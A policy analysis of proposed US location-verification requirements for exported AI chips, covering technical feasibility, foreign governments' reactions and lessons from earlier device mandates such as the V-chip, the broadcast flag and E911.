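The newest AI chips can probably support location verification. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites working prototypes on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Trade groups wanted proof at "global deployment scale", which the spread of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence partly provides, at least for customers who cooperate.

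CSET compared three places to put the signing function, as R Street Institute describes:

- **Ordinary software** is the cheapest but the easiest to tamper with.
- **New hardware** is the most secure, but it can't help with chips already in use.
- **Firmware** is the compromise CSET recommends.

Some chips under export control have no trusted execution environment at all, so a firmware update could not give them the same protection.

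Nvidia's own tool is more limited. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia supports signed attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older H100 and H200. H200 owners can't rely on a prototype, though the H100 prototypes suggest that the limit is partly due to what Nvidia has chosen to support.

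Location checks can be useful despite their limited accuracy. The fund says a ping can place a chip within about 50 miles, while Voltgrid News gives CSET's figure as about 20 miles at best. In fiber, a timing error of a third of a millisecond shifts the estimate by 20 miles. A check with that error couldn't reliably tell a data center in Singapore from one across the strait in Johor, but it could tell Johor from Shenzhen.

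A stolen key would be more serious. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a GPU might extract the secret key that signs its replies. A smuggler could then leave a copy of the key on a cheap computer in Malaysia, where it would answer every ping on time, while the GPU ran in China. They propose recognizing each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, and identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. It is too early to say whether this would work for hundreds of thousands of chips as they age.

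### Would a narrow rule grow into wider control?

O'Grady warned in 2025 that lawmakers might go on to require kill switches, citing the RAND and CNAS reports as evidence that people in Washington wanted such features. So far the prediction looks wrong for this bill, since the drafters moved in the opposite direction that July.

More evidence supports the longer-term worry. The operating license in Representative Bill Foster's planned 2027 bill resembles RAND's original idea. Nvidia's tool also went from optional to mandatory for some customers within a year, without any new law on chip features.

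Some of the supporters' assurances no longer match the June text. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion, but the text would let Commerce require a report whenever a company can't resolve a failed check. The fund also says the chip's owner would control the software, but a smuggler who has the chip can turn the software off. To catch smugglers, the system has to treat a chip's failure to respond as suspicious, which leaves honest owners less free to refuse than the word "control" implies.

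### Which ideas reached the bills?

| Recommendation | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Check location by signal delay | IAPS | Location verification was the main requirement in May 2025; pings became one of several accepted methods that July |
| Keep a central register of chips | IAPS | Commerce may keep one but doesn't have to |
| Make users renew a chip's license | RAND | Never required; the drafters dropped a study that could have led to something similar |
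| Report what chips are processing | CNAS | The May 2025 study included a related idea, workload verification, which the drafters also dropped |
| Study the options before requiring any | Trade associations | In the June 2026 text, but with Commerce in charge and a deadline for the final rule |
| Make one entity responsible for tracking each chip | CSET | Left for Commerce to decide |

Critics have influenced the bill more than their continued opposition suggests. They got the study they asked for, and the bill omits the most intrusive ideas of 2024. Supporters kept a legal deadline, but the bill would let Commerce accept a company's attestation, which is not one of the two methods CSET found workable.

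## How have foreign governments and buyers responded?

China appears to be the only country that has taken formal action against Nvidia over chip tracking. It acted in July 2025, long before any committee voted on the Chip Security Act. Governments that buy American chips have mostly accepted security terms such as permits, reporting duties and investigations. Since November 2026, their complaints have been about export licenses and threatened investment. None of them has publicly agreed to a check inside the chip, though they don't seem to have publicly objected to one.

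### The summons of July 2025

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. The Trump administration had let H20 sales resume about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

In its complaint, quoted by TRT World, the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported chips. It added that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reports that the regulator treated these technologies as a backdoor vulnerability in the H20.

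The regulator's claim probably distorted what American supporters of the bill were saying. They argued that engineers could build a location check from security functions the chips already had, not that Nvidia had installed a working tracker. The regulator named no experts, and it doesn't appear to have published any technical evidence since. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

The summons was legally mild. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that Chinese law doesn't typically treat a summons as a penalty, and the regulator asked only for explanations and documents. Informal pressure followed. Press reports in August 2025 described officials discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had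 designed for China.

### What Beijing let companies buy

China's purchases are better evidence of its priorities than its statements are. In January 2026, Beijing approved some purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

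Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were slow. When ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips, most licensed H200s still had to stay in Hong Kong, which didn't have the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). By early November, about 600,000 were in storage there while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

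Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and left them out of its sales forecast. Kress didn't give a reason. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips, so Nvidia must have either sold most of the Hong Kong stockpile in earlier quarters or not yet counted it as sold.

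### Security, bargaining or industrial policy?

A Chinese ministry has good reason to avoid chips that might send information to Washington, so the security concern is probably sincere, at least for government use. But Beijing let some companies buy the H200, which belongs to the same generation as the H20 and presumably shares most of its security functions. Fear of tracking evidently didn't make Nvidia's chips unacceptable everywhere in China, though Beijing may accept a risk in an internet company's data center that it wouldn't accept in a ministry's.

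Support for domestic chipmakers explains China's import limits better than worry about backdoors does. Reuters attributes the limits to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology, and they stayed in place even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. This explanation relies partly on unnamed sources, but it fits the purchases Beijing allowed, since a government worried mainly about backdoors would have little reason to admit 10,000 chips per company and hold back the rest.

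Bargaining is easier to see in the timing of some official actions. In September 2025, while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid, a different Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated antimonopoly law.

China's response to the US remote access rule of November 2026 also left room for a deal. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington were to "insist on going its own way" and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)), but neither ministry was discussing features in chips.

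Beijing's criticism of the Chip Security Act has been more general. In July 2026, when senators planned to add the act and two other chip bills to the defense bill, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "inserting negative content about China" and warned of damage to supply chains. The embassy's statement, as Chow quotes it, didn't mention tracking or backdoors, even though the package contained the proposal that prompted the 2025 summons.

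The embassy may have used standard language for all three bills. A month earlier, the commerce ministry had made a similar complaint about supply chains in response to guidance that applied US license requirements to Chinese companies abroad (Xinhua, *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply*, 2026). Lawyers regarded that guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction (Liu, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, 2026). Since Beijing protests against weak and strong measures in much the same terms, the July statement is little help in predicting how it would react if the act passed.

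A location mandate could hardly reduce Nvidia's licensed sales to China now, since Nvidia forecasts none for these chips. The summons is still the best evidence for the industry's argument about trust, because it shows that a rival government can use a proposal alone to cast doubt on American hardware. But Beijing made its accusation when no mandate existed, so defeating the bill wouldn't necessarily protect Nvidia from another accusation.

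### Buyers in the Gulf and Asia

The governments in the table want American chips and also do business with China. The terms listed are those on public record.

| Buyer | Security terms or cooperation | Main request or complaint |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Security and reporting duties in the 2025 licenses, details unpublished | More chips; no public complaint about checks in the chip |
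| Malaysia | Permits for moving US AI chips out of the country since July 2025 | Names of importers; no limits on Chinese investors |
| Singapore | Investigations into false declarations about servers | "Trusted access" for legitimate companies, and more help from US investigators |
| Indonesia | A raid in an inquiry the FBI requested | Still reviewing the effect on investment |
| India | General cooperation on export controls | More trade in GPUs |

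Gulf buyers have probably accepted the most demanding conditions. G42, the Emirati AI company, agreed to phase out Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. That meant replacing working equipment, which is a much greater burden than having chips respond to location checks.

Gulf governments could plausibly accept location verification if it came with a large supply of chips, and the unpublished terms of their 2025 licenses may already include it.

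### Malaysia's permits and missing records

Malaysia has the most to lose from tighter controls on chip exports. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit advanced AI chips of American origin. The rule brought Malaysian law closer to American policy but gave US officials no new access to Malaysian data centers. It also relies on exporters to apply for permits, which smugglers are unlikely to do.

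On December 1, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials were struggling to enforce American rules on AI chips because they lacked proper records of who had bought them. Malaysia had asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

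The permits control chips leaving Malaysia, but without import records, officials can't easily tell which chips have gone missing. The optional register in the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would fill this gap only if Commerce shared its contents with Malaysia. The November rule may help sooner, since license applications and exporters' reports should show BIS where many new chips are going.

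Johari's request is the closest a buyer's government has come to asking for the information a mandate would produce. But he asked for customer names, not signals from the chips, so his request is weak evidence that Malaysia supports location verification.

Officials have otherwise mostly told companies to comply. Malaysia planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington formally communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, Malaysia urged data centers to cut ties with all seven (Goh, *US AI chip blacklist*, 2026). Malaysia's data centers rent out much of their capacity, and The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government also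 asked how the new rule applied to operators that provide computing to third parties.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on December 1 that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)).

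Anwar described a condition under which chips that American companies make in Malaysia could go only to the United States. The November rule is about advanced chips shipped to Malaysia, so he was either describing a separate negotiation or misdescribing the rule. Either way, his statement is weak evidence of how Malaysia would respond to a tracking requirement.

### Singapore, Indonesia and India

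Singapore's main concern is its reputation. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025 attributed 18% of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, while less than 2% came from products shipped there. Companies often buy centrally in Singapore and take delivery elsewhere. This is legal, but it makes an invoice poor evidence of where a chip is.

After the November rule came out, a Singapore government spokesperson said the country did not condone companies using their association with it to break other countries' laws (Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Digital minister Josephine Teo said the government would work to keep "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Teo didn't say how a business would prove it deserved this access, but a location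 check or an audit could be part of the proof.

Singapore is investigating Megaspeed as part of a larger inquiry into possible false declarations over server purchases, which lets it act under its own law without enforcing American export controls. But its home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving Super Micro. Malaysia has a similar complaint, and both governments say they need information from the United States to do what Washington wants.

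Indonesia has allowed a more intrusive check. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided the local Megaspeed subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI had requested to trace Nvidia chips. Ang reports that they found unused server racks with no GPUs, which suggests the chips were never installed there. The raid couldn't show where the chips had gone. A system that required regular replies from the chips couldn't have shown this either, but it might have revealed months earlier that they were missing.

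India is not among the five countries named in the November rule, so it has had less reason to react. In a February 2026 joint statement on trade, India and the United States said they would increase trade in GPUs and other data center equipment and cooperate on export controls. The statement didn't mention checks built into chips, and India does not appear to have taken a position on them.

### Europe and the Asian allies

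Europeans have debated their general dependence on American technology more than chip tracking. In May 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft said it had never cut off its services to the court, but politicians and companies cited the case as a reason to buy European cloud services.

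A kill switch would confirm the fear behind that debate. Location verification gives much less reason for it, though European buyers might still worry that a firmware update could add other functions.

The European Union's official position has been accommodating. When the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, two European commissioners objected that member states should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. In August 2025 the EU said in a joint statement with the United States that it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to prevent leakage to "destinations of concern". The United States said it would try to make exports easier once those requirements were in place.

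The EU has made the clearest public offer so far to accept security terms in return for supply. The public statement didn't specify the requirements, so the EU could meet them through customer screening alone, without any change to chip firmware. Still, the EU would find it awkward to reject a narrow location check on principle after agreeing to the aim.

The Dutch government's objection to the MATCH Act is about chipmaking machines, which the Chip Security Act doesn't cover.

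Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have said little about governance features, and none of them seems to have publicly supported or opposed a location mandate, perhaps just because they have more urgent disputes with Washington. Taiwan tightened its own controls in June 2025 by adding the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its export blacklist. Export delays could hurt South Korea as both a supplier and a buyer, since Samsung and SK Hynix sell memory for AI chips, and Korean companies and the government plan to buy more than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs. Japan supplies chipmaking equipment, so it has more reason to lobby on the MATCH Act than on chip tracking.

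### How foreign reactions reach Washington

Chipmakers mostly cite foreign reactions to warn about lost sales. No public sales figures yet show that a customer rejected an American AI chip because of a location feature. Nvidia has lost business because of China's import limits, but Beijing imposed them on chips that weren't subject to a location-feature mandate. Nvidia's compulsory tracking for foreign neoclouds began too recently to show up in sales figures.

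Malaysia offers better evidence of the harm broad controls can do. Banking executives said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers had stalled, Teoh (2026) reported on November 13 in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. The rule came out three days later, so the smuggling scandal and the prospect of restrictions were enough to deter lenders. Supporters of a mandate could cite this as a reason to check individual chips instead of requiring licenses for a whole country, though the Chip Security Act doesn't guarantee that checks would replace licenses.

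Foreign leaders have mostly taken their complaints to the administration. Anwar raised Malaysia's position with Trump at a summit in Manila, and also with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. By December 6, Anwar had discussed the restrictions with Singapore's prime minister and hoped for a common position among Southeast Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). A joint position would be more influential, but Malaysia has limited leverage because, as Anwar told parliament, the country has "no other choice" if it wants to advance its chip industry.

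Commerce can change its rule in response to such complaints, but it would have less freedom under a statute, although the June text would still let it treat regions and companies differently. Foreign governments that expect to negotiate may therefore prefer a rule to a law, even if the law requires less.

Chinese objections to a mandate probably increase support for it in Congress. Few members want to be seen dropping a provision because the Chinese embassy disliked it, and sponsors can present Beijing's protest as a sign that the bill would work. Complaints from Singapore or the Netherlands are harder to dismiss because Congress wants those countries' cooperation.

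Foreign buyers can also formally propose a trade in public comments on the November rule. A Malaysian or Singaporean operator could offer to let its chips answer pings in return for the license exemption that American-headquartered companies already have (Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026)). By early December, none had publicly made that offer.

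## What do earlier US mandates for device features show?

Since 1990 the US government has several times required companies to build features into electronic products, or tried to persuade them to. Three of the five cases below lasted: a blocking chip in televisions, location-finding for emergency calls from mobile phones, and wiretap access in telephone networks. The other two failed because customers rejected an encryption chip that gave the government access, and a court struck down a copy-protection rule for digital televisions. Emergency location is the closest technical parallel to location verification for AI chips. It took much longer than regulators planned, even though callers wanted rescuers to find them.

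### The V-chip

The V-chip lets parents block television programs by their ratings. It grew out of circuitry that a 1990 law already required in television sets to display captions for deaf viewers. In September 1995, a chipmaker told The Christian Science Monitor (*Electronics Industry Wants To Offer V-Chip on Its Own*) that a V-chip would cost $4 to $6 and replace a caption chip costing $2 to $3, which implies an extra $1 to $4 per set. Representative Edward Markey, who coined the name, told the Los Angeles Times (*'V-Chip' for TVs*) that it would cost less than $1. Other published estimates went as high as $40 (Smith 1998, *V-Chip and TV Ratings*).

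Electronics companies liked the V-chip but didn't want to be required to install it. Markey's spokeswoman said that only broadcasters hated the idea and that the Electronic Industries Association was helping to develop the technology (Washington Technology's *V-Chip* (1995)). A month later, the association told the Monitor that Congress was trying to mandate something the industry was already working out voluntarily, and that companies would agree on a system by the end of the year if Congress didn't intervene.

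In February 1996, Congress directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to require the V-chip in televisions with screens of 13 inches or more. The directive is in Section 551 of the Telecommunications Act, which the FCC's *Excerpts from V-Chip Legislation* reproduces. The FCC had to consult manufacturers on when the requirement would take effect and give them at least two years to comply.

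The chip was useless unless someone rated the programs, so the law also gave broadcasters and cable companies a year to set up a voluntary rating system. If the FCC found their system unacceptable, it would issue its own guidelines.

The broadcast networks had promised for months to sue. The Los Angeles Times article *V-Chip Mandate Puts the Networks in Touchy Situation* reported that they hesitated after the law passed because they feared losing public support even if they won in court. Cable companies supported the V-chip, which left the networks more isolated. On February 29, 1996, industry executives met President Clinton and agreed to rate their own programs.

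Their first system, announced that December, gave only age categories. Parents' groups and some members of Congress wanted to know why a program had received its rating. In July 1997 most of the industry agreed to add letters for sex, violence, language and suggestive dialogue. In exchange, Smith reports, many of the main critics in Congress promised not to pursue legislation on ratings, content or scheduling for several years. Some key senators would not make that promise, and NBC refused to use the letters.

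The FCC had proposed that half of all television models include the V-chip by July 1998. Manufacturers replied that designing a television took 18 to 24 months and that they couldn't start until the rules were final. The FCC accepted this in *Technical Requirements to Enable Blocking of Video Programming based on Program Ratings* (1998) and moved the deadlines to July 1999 for half the models and January 2000 for the rest. It also adopted the industry's technical standards instead of writing new ones.

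The FCC settled several disputes about coverage by following the wording of the statute. Philips asked it to exempt televisions in hospitals and hotels, but the agency refused because Congress had exempted only small screens. It also did not apply the mandate to tuner cards that people bought separately for their computers, because a card has no screen.

The feature closely resembled one already in television sets, yet almost four years passed between the law and full coverage. At that pace, a chip law signed in December 2026 would take full effect in late 2030, though a firmware update should take much less time than a new television design.

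### How few parents used it

A national survey of 800 parents in mid-2001 found that 40% owned a television with a V-chip, but more than half of those owners didn't know it. Only 17% of owners, or 7% of all parents, were using the V-chip to block programs (Kaiser Family Foundation, *Few Parents Use V-Chip to Block TV Sex and Violence*, 2001).

An experiment in Philadelphia helps to explain why. For *Parents’ Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children’s Television Use*, Jordan and Woodard (2003) gave televisions with a V-chip to 110 families with children aged seven to ten. They trained 58 families to use the chip and gave the other 52 only a general tour of the television. After a year, nine families (8%) had the chip switched on, and 77 (70%) had never tried it.

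Training helped a little, with 36% of the trained families trying the V-chip compared with 23% of the others. But setting it up meant going through at least five menus, and 35% of the families said their television couldn't block programs by rating, although the researchers had told them it could. About a third of those who never tried the V-chip said they didn't need it.

The researchers then set up the chip for 28 families, who agreed to leave it on for a month. The mothers' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10. The group was small and had volunteered to use the chip, but the result suggests that inconvenience kept many parents from using a feature they would have liked.

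The share of all parents who used the V-chip rose to 15% by 2007. That year the FCC concluded that the V-chip had limited effectiveness in protecting children from violent programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011). In April 2026 the FCC (2026) was still asking whether the public knew that the V-chip could block programs.

In the same notice, the FCC asked whether ratings should include information for parents about gender identity themes, which the 1996 law doesn't mention. It was only seeking comments, and the industry still runs the ratings. But the notice shows that officials can look for new uses for a required feature decades later, which is one of chipmakers' worries about location verification.

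Congress therefore got the V-chip into televisions but had much less success getting families to use it. A law that required location verification in AI chips but let data centers leave it off would have a worse version of this problem. Parents who ignored the V-chip were mostly busy or confused, whereas a smuggler would have a strong reason to switch off the location check.

### The broadcast flag

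The broadcast flag was a digital code that a television station could send with a program. A receiver that detected the flag would restrict how its owner could share the program, mainly to stop people from putting it on the internet. Viewers could still make copies for personal use.

Film studios and broadcasters wanted the rule and told the FCC that without protection they would move their most valuable programs from free television to pay services. More than 80 representatives of the electronics, computing, film, cable and broadcast industries had discussed the technology between November 2001 and June 2002. They agreed on how to send the signal but not on other parts of the system.

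The FCC adopted the broadcast flag rule in November 2003, for receivers made from July 1, 2005. In *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003), the FCC conceded that widespread copying of high-value digital broadcasts was "not imminent" but argued that it had to act before the problem arose. One commenter had estimated that uploading an hour of high-definition television could take four days on an ordinary home connection. The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the studios' trade group, described the flag as a "speed bump" and said it would add little or nothing to the cost of a receiver.

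Thousands of people wrote to the FCC to object to the broadcast flag rule, and nine library and consumer organizations sued. To bring the case, they had to show that the rule would harm at least one of their members. A librarian at North Carolina State University described how her library helped a professor put short clips from a Spanish-language program online for a distance-learning course. Nobody disputed that this was legal, and the flag would probably have prevented it.

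The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the libraries on May 6, 2005, eight weeks before the manufacturing deadline. The FCC had named no specific law that allowed the rule and relied instead on its "ancillary" jurisdiction, an implied power to regulate communications when this helps it carry out duties Congress has given it. In *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (FindLaw), the court held that this power covered televisions only while they were receiving a broadcast. Because the flag took effect afterward, the court called the rule "ancillary to nothing".

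The judges also looked at two earlier laws. Congress passed one in 1962 to let the FCC require televisions to receive all channels, and another in 1982 to let it protect home electronics from radio interference. Neither law would have been necessary if the FCC already had general power over receiver design. One commissioner who voted for the flag had said at the time that she was unsure the agency had the authority.

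By then the electronics industry had started developing compliant devices, Senator Ted Stevens said at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. Supporters tried to attach the flag to the FCC's budget, but consumer groups found out and lawmakers received many protests (TV Technology's *Broadcast flag dispute continues*). Two later bills to give the FCC the missing authority did not become law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Protection of Digital Television* (2007).

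Supporters of the Chip Security Act are trying to pass their measure as part of a larger bill, as supporters of the broadcast flag did. They are in a better position, because their bill has had a public committee vote and few members of the public would notice a location check in a data center. But the broadcast flag failed even with a rich industry behind it, and the companies that would profit directly from tracking AI chips are small.

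### E911: finding people who call for help

When someone calls 911 from a landline, the telephone company's records usually show the address. Those records couldn't locate mobile phones, and callers often can't say where they are. On June 12, 1996, the FCC ordered wireless carriers to provide Enhanced 911, or E911, which sends the caller's number and location to the emergency call center. The agency then received 16 petitions to reconsider the order (FCC 1997).

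According to FindLaw's *GPS Update*, the order gave carriers until October 1, 2001, to locate callers to within 125 meters at least 67% of the time. Carriers could use the network, for example by comparing when a phone's signal reached several towers, or put a GPS receiver in the phone. GPS was more precise but required customers to have new phones.

In 1999 the FCC changed its standard for locating wireless 911 callers to allow both network-based and phone-based methods. Network-based methods had to locate 67% of calls to within 100 meters and 95% to within 300 meters. For phones that found their own position, the limits were 50 and 150 meters (FCC, 1999).

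Carriers then asked for exceptions. VoiceStream, a carrier that later became T-Mobile USA, got a waiver in 2000 for a system that combined both methods. As a first step, it had to locate 67% of calls to within 1,000 meters by the end of 2001 (FCC (2000)). A 1,000-meter radius covers 100 times the area of a 100-meter radius, so this would have been of little use to an ambulance crew in a city. In the same order, the FCC decided that a carrier would meet its final target when 95% of its customers' phones could report their location.

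A year later, the FCC (2001) said it had recognized during the proceeding that its schedule was aggressive, given how much the technology still had to improve. Carriers' deadlines also depended on local call centers, because a carrier did not have to provide locations until a center asked for them. Many centers first needed new equipment to receive the data.

Disputes over costs caused further delay. Under the 1996 order, carriers had to comply only if there was an arrangement for them to recover their costs, and they argued with state and local governments over what that arrangement should be. The FCC dropped this condition in late 1999, and a federal appeals court upheld the change in 2001. Carriers then had to cover their own costs, which they could pass on to customers, while local governments paid for the call centers, often from fees on phone bills.

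Urgent Communications' *FCC sets E911 deadlines* reported that carriers could meet the standard while giving emergency crews almost worthless locations in some places, because they averaged their results over a whole state or region. In 2007 the FCC told carriers to meet the standard in each call center's area, with annual targets and a final deadline of September 11, 2012 (FCC (2010)). Carriers challenged this in court, and the FCC replaced the schedule in 2010. The new rules kept local measurement, by county or call center, but lowered the second threshold from 95% of calls to 90% (FCC (2011)).

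The FCC later decided to phase out the looser network standard after 2019 (Ford, *FCC to sunset network-based accuracy rules for 911 service*). In 2015, almost 19 years after its first order, it added rules for finding callers indoors (FCC, *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements*).

E911 eventually succeeded, partly because phone makers and carriers found other uses for location. In 1999 many people already expected phones to become the largest market for GPS, and customers later wanted maps and directions regardless of any mandate. Nvidia's customers may value software that tracks the health of their chips, but few need software to report which country their data center is in, because they already know.

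### The Clipper chip and CALEA

The government's two attempts to get access to private communications in the early 1990s had very different results.

The National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip to encrypt telephone calls while letting the government listen with legal authorization. At the start of each call, the chip sent a copy of that call's key, encrypted with a second key that the government could obtain (Blaze, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*). The National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury Department would hold the government's keys (EPIC).

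The US government never required private companies to use the Clipper chip. The White House (1994) said companies could use it voluntarily and export it. Officials persuaded AT&T to put the chip in a secure telephone it had already designed, but civil liberties groups and software companies objected, and businesses boycotted the idea (Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023)).

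Matt Blaze, a computer scientist then at AT&T, also found in 1994 that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. The chip used only a 16-bit number to check the part of the message that carried the key, so a user could try random values until the chip accepted a fake, after about 65,000 attempts on average. By 1996 the proposal was dead, according to the EFF, a digital rights group that had opposed it.

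Nvidia's security chief cites Clipper as a warning against kill switches. Clipper is fair evidence that government access can create security flaws and put buyers off. It is weaker evidence on whether a legal requirement would survive, because customers were free to refuse Clipper. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four explanations for the policy's failure, including conflict with Congress and companies' fears for their growth abroad, and notes that scholars have done little to establish how much each mattered.

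The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), passed in October 1994, requires telephone companies to build their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Customers couldn't avoid this by choosing a different phone. Congress debated the law while the Clipper chip was getting most of the attention, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005).

Congress made the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 easier for companies to accept. It authorized $500 million to pay carriers for changes to older equipment, let industry groups write the technical standards, and barred law enforcement agencies from dictating specific designs. Carriers had to decrypt messages only if they had supplied the encryption and could undo it. The FCC still postponed the main deadline from October 1998 to June 2000.

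CALEA is still in force and covers more services than it first did. In 2005 the FCC extended it to broadband providers and some internet telephone services, and an appeals court upheld the extension the following year.

It has also given critics of required access a strong example. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. A database of AI chip locations would raise the same worry, though its contents would be less sensitive.

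### The five cases compared

| | V-chip | Broadcast flag | E911 location | Clipper chip | CALEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | 1996 statute | FCC rule with no specific statute | FCC rules for carriers it licenses | Voluntary federal program | 1994 statute |
| Who paid | Manufacturers, then television buyers | Manufacturers and buyers would have paid | Carriers and their customers; local governments for call centers | Buyers of equipped phones; government for key storage | Carriers, with federal money for older equipment |
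| Who benefited | Parents who used it | Film studios and broadcasters | Callers and emergency services | Police and intelligence agencies | Police and intelligence agencies |
| Did users want it? | Many worried about television content, but few used the chip | Mostly no | Yes | Mostly no | They had little say |
| Technical readiness | High; close to caption circuitry | Fairly high; companies had begun development | Low in 1996 | Working chip with a serious flaw | Mixed; standards and upgrades took years |
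| Organized opposition | Broadcasters; electronics makers opposed the duty | Libraries, consumer groups and some technology companies | Carriers, mainly over cost and timing | Civil liberties groups and software companies | Carriers and civil liberties groups |
| Result | In new televisions by 2000, little used | Struck down in 2005 | Widely adopted after long delays | Dead by 1996 | In force and later extended |

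Five hand-picked cases can't establish a rule about which mandates succeed. The table lists six possible explanations for five results, so several theories would fit all five results. These cases are also famous, partly because people fought over them, and less contested mandates may have gone better. For example, new televisions had caption circuitry by 1993 because of a 1990 law. If that case replaced Clipper, which wasn't a mandate for private companies, device mandates would look considerably easier.

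Whether these mandates worked is also partly a matter of judgment. The V-chip mandate succeeded in putting the chip in televisions, but it was closer to a failure if the measure is how many families use it.

### What carries over to AI chips

Legal authority is the condition that carries over most easily to AI chips. Both features that Congress required by statute lasted, and the FCC lost the broadcast flag because no statute authorized it. The Chip Security Act would give Commerce specific authority. Without it, Commerce would still have a stronger legal basis than the FCC had, at least for chips that need an export license. E911 shows that an agency can sometimes impose a lasting feature without a specific statute if companies already depend on its licenses.

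Technical readiness is harder to judge. Ping-based verification can build on existing technology, as the V-chip did, because newer chips already have security functions it can use. But the FCC set accuracy targets for E911 before carriers knew how to meet them, then spent years revising the targets and granting waivers. The June 2026 version of the chip bill reduces the risk of setting requirements too early by requiring a study, but its one-year deadline for a final rule looks short given that E911 carriers missed a deadline they had more than five years to meet.

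Companies that already had a working product have also opposed earlier mandates. Electronics makers told Congress in 1995 that they would offer the V-chip voluntarily, and Congress required it anyway. Congress could still impose a mandate on AI chips despite Nvidia's tracking policy for foreign cloud companies. The V-chip was easier to mandate, though, because parents were a large and sympathetic group of voters, and AI chip smuggling has no comparable group of victims demanding action.

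### Where the comparison breaks down

The V-chip law covered televisions made or sold in the United States. A Japanese manufacturer had to comply to reach American customers, and the FCC could inspect its televisions in American shops. Most of the chips at issue in the Chip Security Act leave the country. The Commerce Department can stop a shipment before export, but it has to rely on the operator, the Malaysian government or the chips themselves to check later that chips in a data center in Johor, Malaysia, still run the required firmware.

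Getting companies to agree on a standard is easier for AI chips than it was for televisions, because Nvidia dominates the market. The FCC had to find a standard that many television makers and broadcasters could share, and the industry didn't finish one of the key documents until October 1997. Nvidia could put a location check into most of the world's leading AI chips without waiting for its competitors to agree.

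A dominant supplier makes it harder for officials to check what companies tell them. When television makers said a new design took 18 to 24 months, the FCC could see that several of them gave the same schedule. If one carrier said a location standard was impossible, the FCC could ask why another carrier was meeting it. The Commerce Department could compare Nvidia's claims only with those of AMD and a few smaller chipmakers, and it might have to rely on Nvidia for much of what it knew about Nvidia's firmware.

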